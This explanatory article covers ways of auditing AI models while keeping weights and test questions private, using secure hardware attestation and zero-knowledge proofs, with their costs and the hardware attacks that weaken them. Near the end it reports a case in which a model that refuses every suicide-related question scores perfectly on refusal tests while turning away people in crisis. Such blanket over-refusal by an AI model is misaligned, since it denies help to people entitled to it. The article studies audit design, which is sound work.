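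Many modern processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which program it is running, using a key that the manufacturer installed. This is called remote attestation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using such hardware for audits of AI models, which would work roughly as follows:

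1. The developer and the evaluator inspect the testing program and agree on its hash.
2. The chip loads the program and signs a statement that includes the hash.
3. Both parties check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, in a form that only this program can open.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score, together with hashes of the model and the questions.
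5. Readers check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

The evaluator can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. A customer with access to suitable hardware could also check that the model answering their questions has the same hash as the one that passed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the approach removes the need to trust the auditing organisation's staff or equipment. An auditor like BF Borgers could not produce a signed score for a test that never ran.

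Evaluators also need to keep their questions private, because a developer that can read them learns what the evaluator suspects and can prepare for the next round. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most work on access has focused on developers' security concerns, and that evaluations will be hard to trust if evaluators lack privacy.

Secure hardware slows a model only slightly. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 chip and found that it was less than 7% for most typical language model queries and close to zero for larger models.

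The weak point is the hardware, and *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that its method depends on trusted hardware providers. In 2024, academic researchers demonstrated BadRAM, an attack that uses about $10 of equipment to tamper with a computer's memory modules, defeat the protection on AMD processors and fake attestations. AMD issued a fix. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack used a device costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from newer Intel and AMD systems. Both attacks require physical access to the machine, which an AI developer has in its own data centre. An audit would be safer on a computer in someone else's building, with seals and cameras like those that nuclear inspectors use.

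The program can run only what both parties have agreed to, so the hardware suits fixed tests better than an investigator who bases each question on the last answer. In principle, an automated investigator like the one Anthropic built could run inside the sealed area and release only the flaws it found. The developer would probably want to inspect anything it released, since a transcript can reveal trade secrets.

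### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the person who ran a calculation prove that the published result is correct without revealing the private data used, so the checker relies on mathematics instead of trusting the chip's manufacturer. The method turns the calculation into a very large set of equations, and the proof shows that the prover knows hidden values that satisfy all of them. Anyone who altered a step would have a negligible chance of passing the check.

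ZkAudit, a protocol from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), applies this to machine learning in two parts. First, the developer publishes hashes of its training data and finished weights, then proves that training a model of a stated design on that data produced those weights. Second, an auditor requests any calculation on the data or weights, such as a search for a particular novel in the training data. The developer returns the answer with a proof that it ran the calculation correctly on the data and weights it had committed to. The auditor learns nothing else about the data or weights.

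The developer fixes the weights before it sees the auditor's request, so it can't retrain the model to suit that request, though it could have trained for a test it expected. According to the paper, ZkAudit also reveals the model's design, and it doesn't protect against tampering with the training data because it proves only that the developer used the data faithfully. The developer would need further proofs to show that customers' answers come from the audited weights.

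Proofs take far more computing time than secure hardware. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At one proof per answer, a test with 1,000 answers would take about ten days on one machine like theirs. An agent test with 500 tasks and 200 replies per task would take almost three years. The grant evaluation paper calls proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive".

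Proofs of training are even slower to produce. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes this research as beginning to formalise the problem and build prototypes. One prototype, Kaizen (2024), took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and leading language models are many thousands of times larger. Checking the finished proof took about an eighth of a second, however many steps it covered. This suits audits, because the auditee does almost all the computation and any number of readers can check the result quickly.

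Readers who trust the chip manufacturer can currently get a verified test of a large model through secure hardware, but those who don't can get proofs mostly for smaller models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which presents another system for zero-knowledge audits, divides the options similarly. It recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which readers want evidence they can recheck and will trust only the cryptography, proofs of a sample for a constant stream of results, and secure hardware where people trust the hardware.

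The survey also describes Confidential-PROFITT, which lets a developer prove that it trained a decision tree, a simple kind of model, under a fairness rule without revealing the tree or the data. An employer in New York could use something similar to prove that its hiring software met a chosen impact ratio without publishing anyone's application. Readers would no longer have to trust the auditor's arithmetic, but the ratio would still omit the same information.

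Secure hardware and proofs can therefore protect the auditee's secrets and show that the calculation was done honestly, but they don't show whether the test measures the risk. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports an example from a November 2026 Anthropic paper. Many tests count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, so a model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly. It would also turn away people in crisis who needed support. A developer could prove that score publicly without revealing any of the model's weights, but the proof would not make the model safer for those people.

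Anthropic also warns that a model may handle the first message of a conversation well but give way by the fifth. It recommends that measurement specialists design tests with subject experts, who know which risks are realistic and what a good answer would be.
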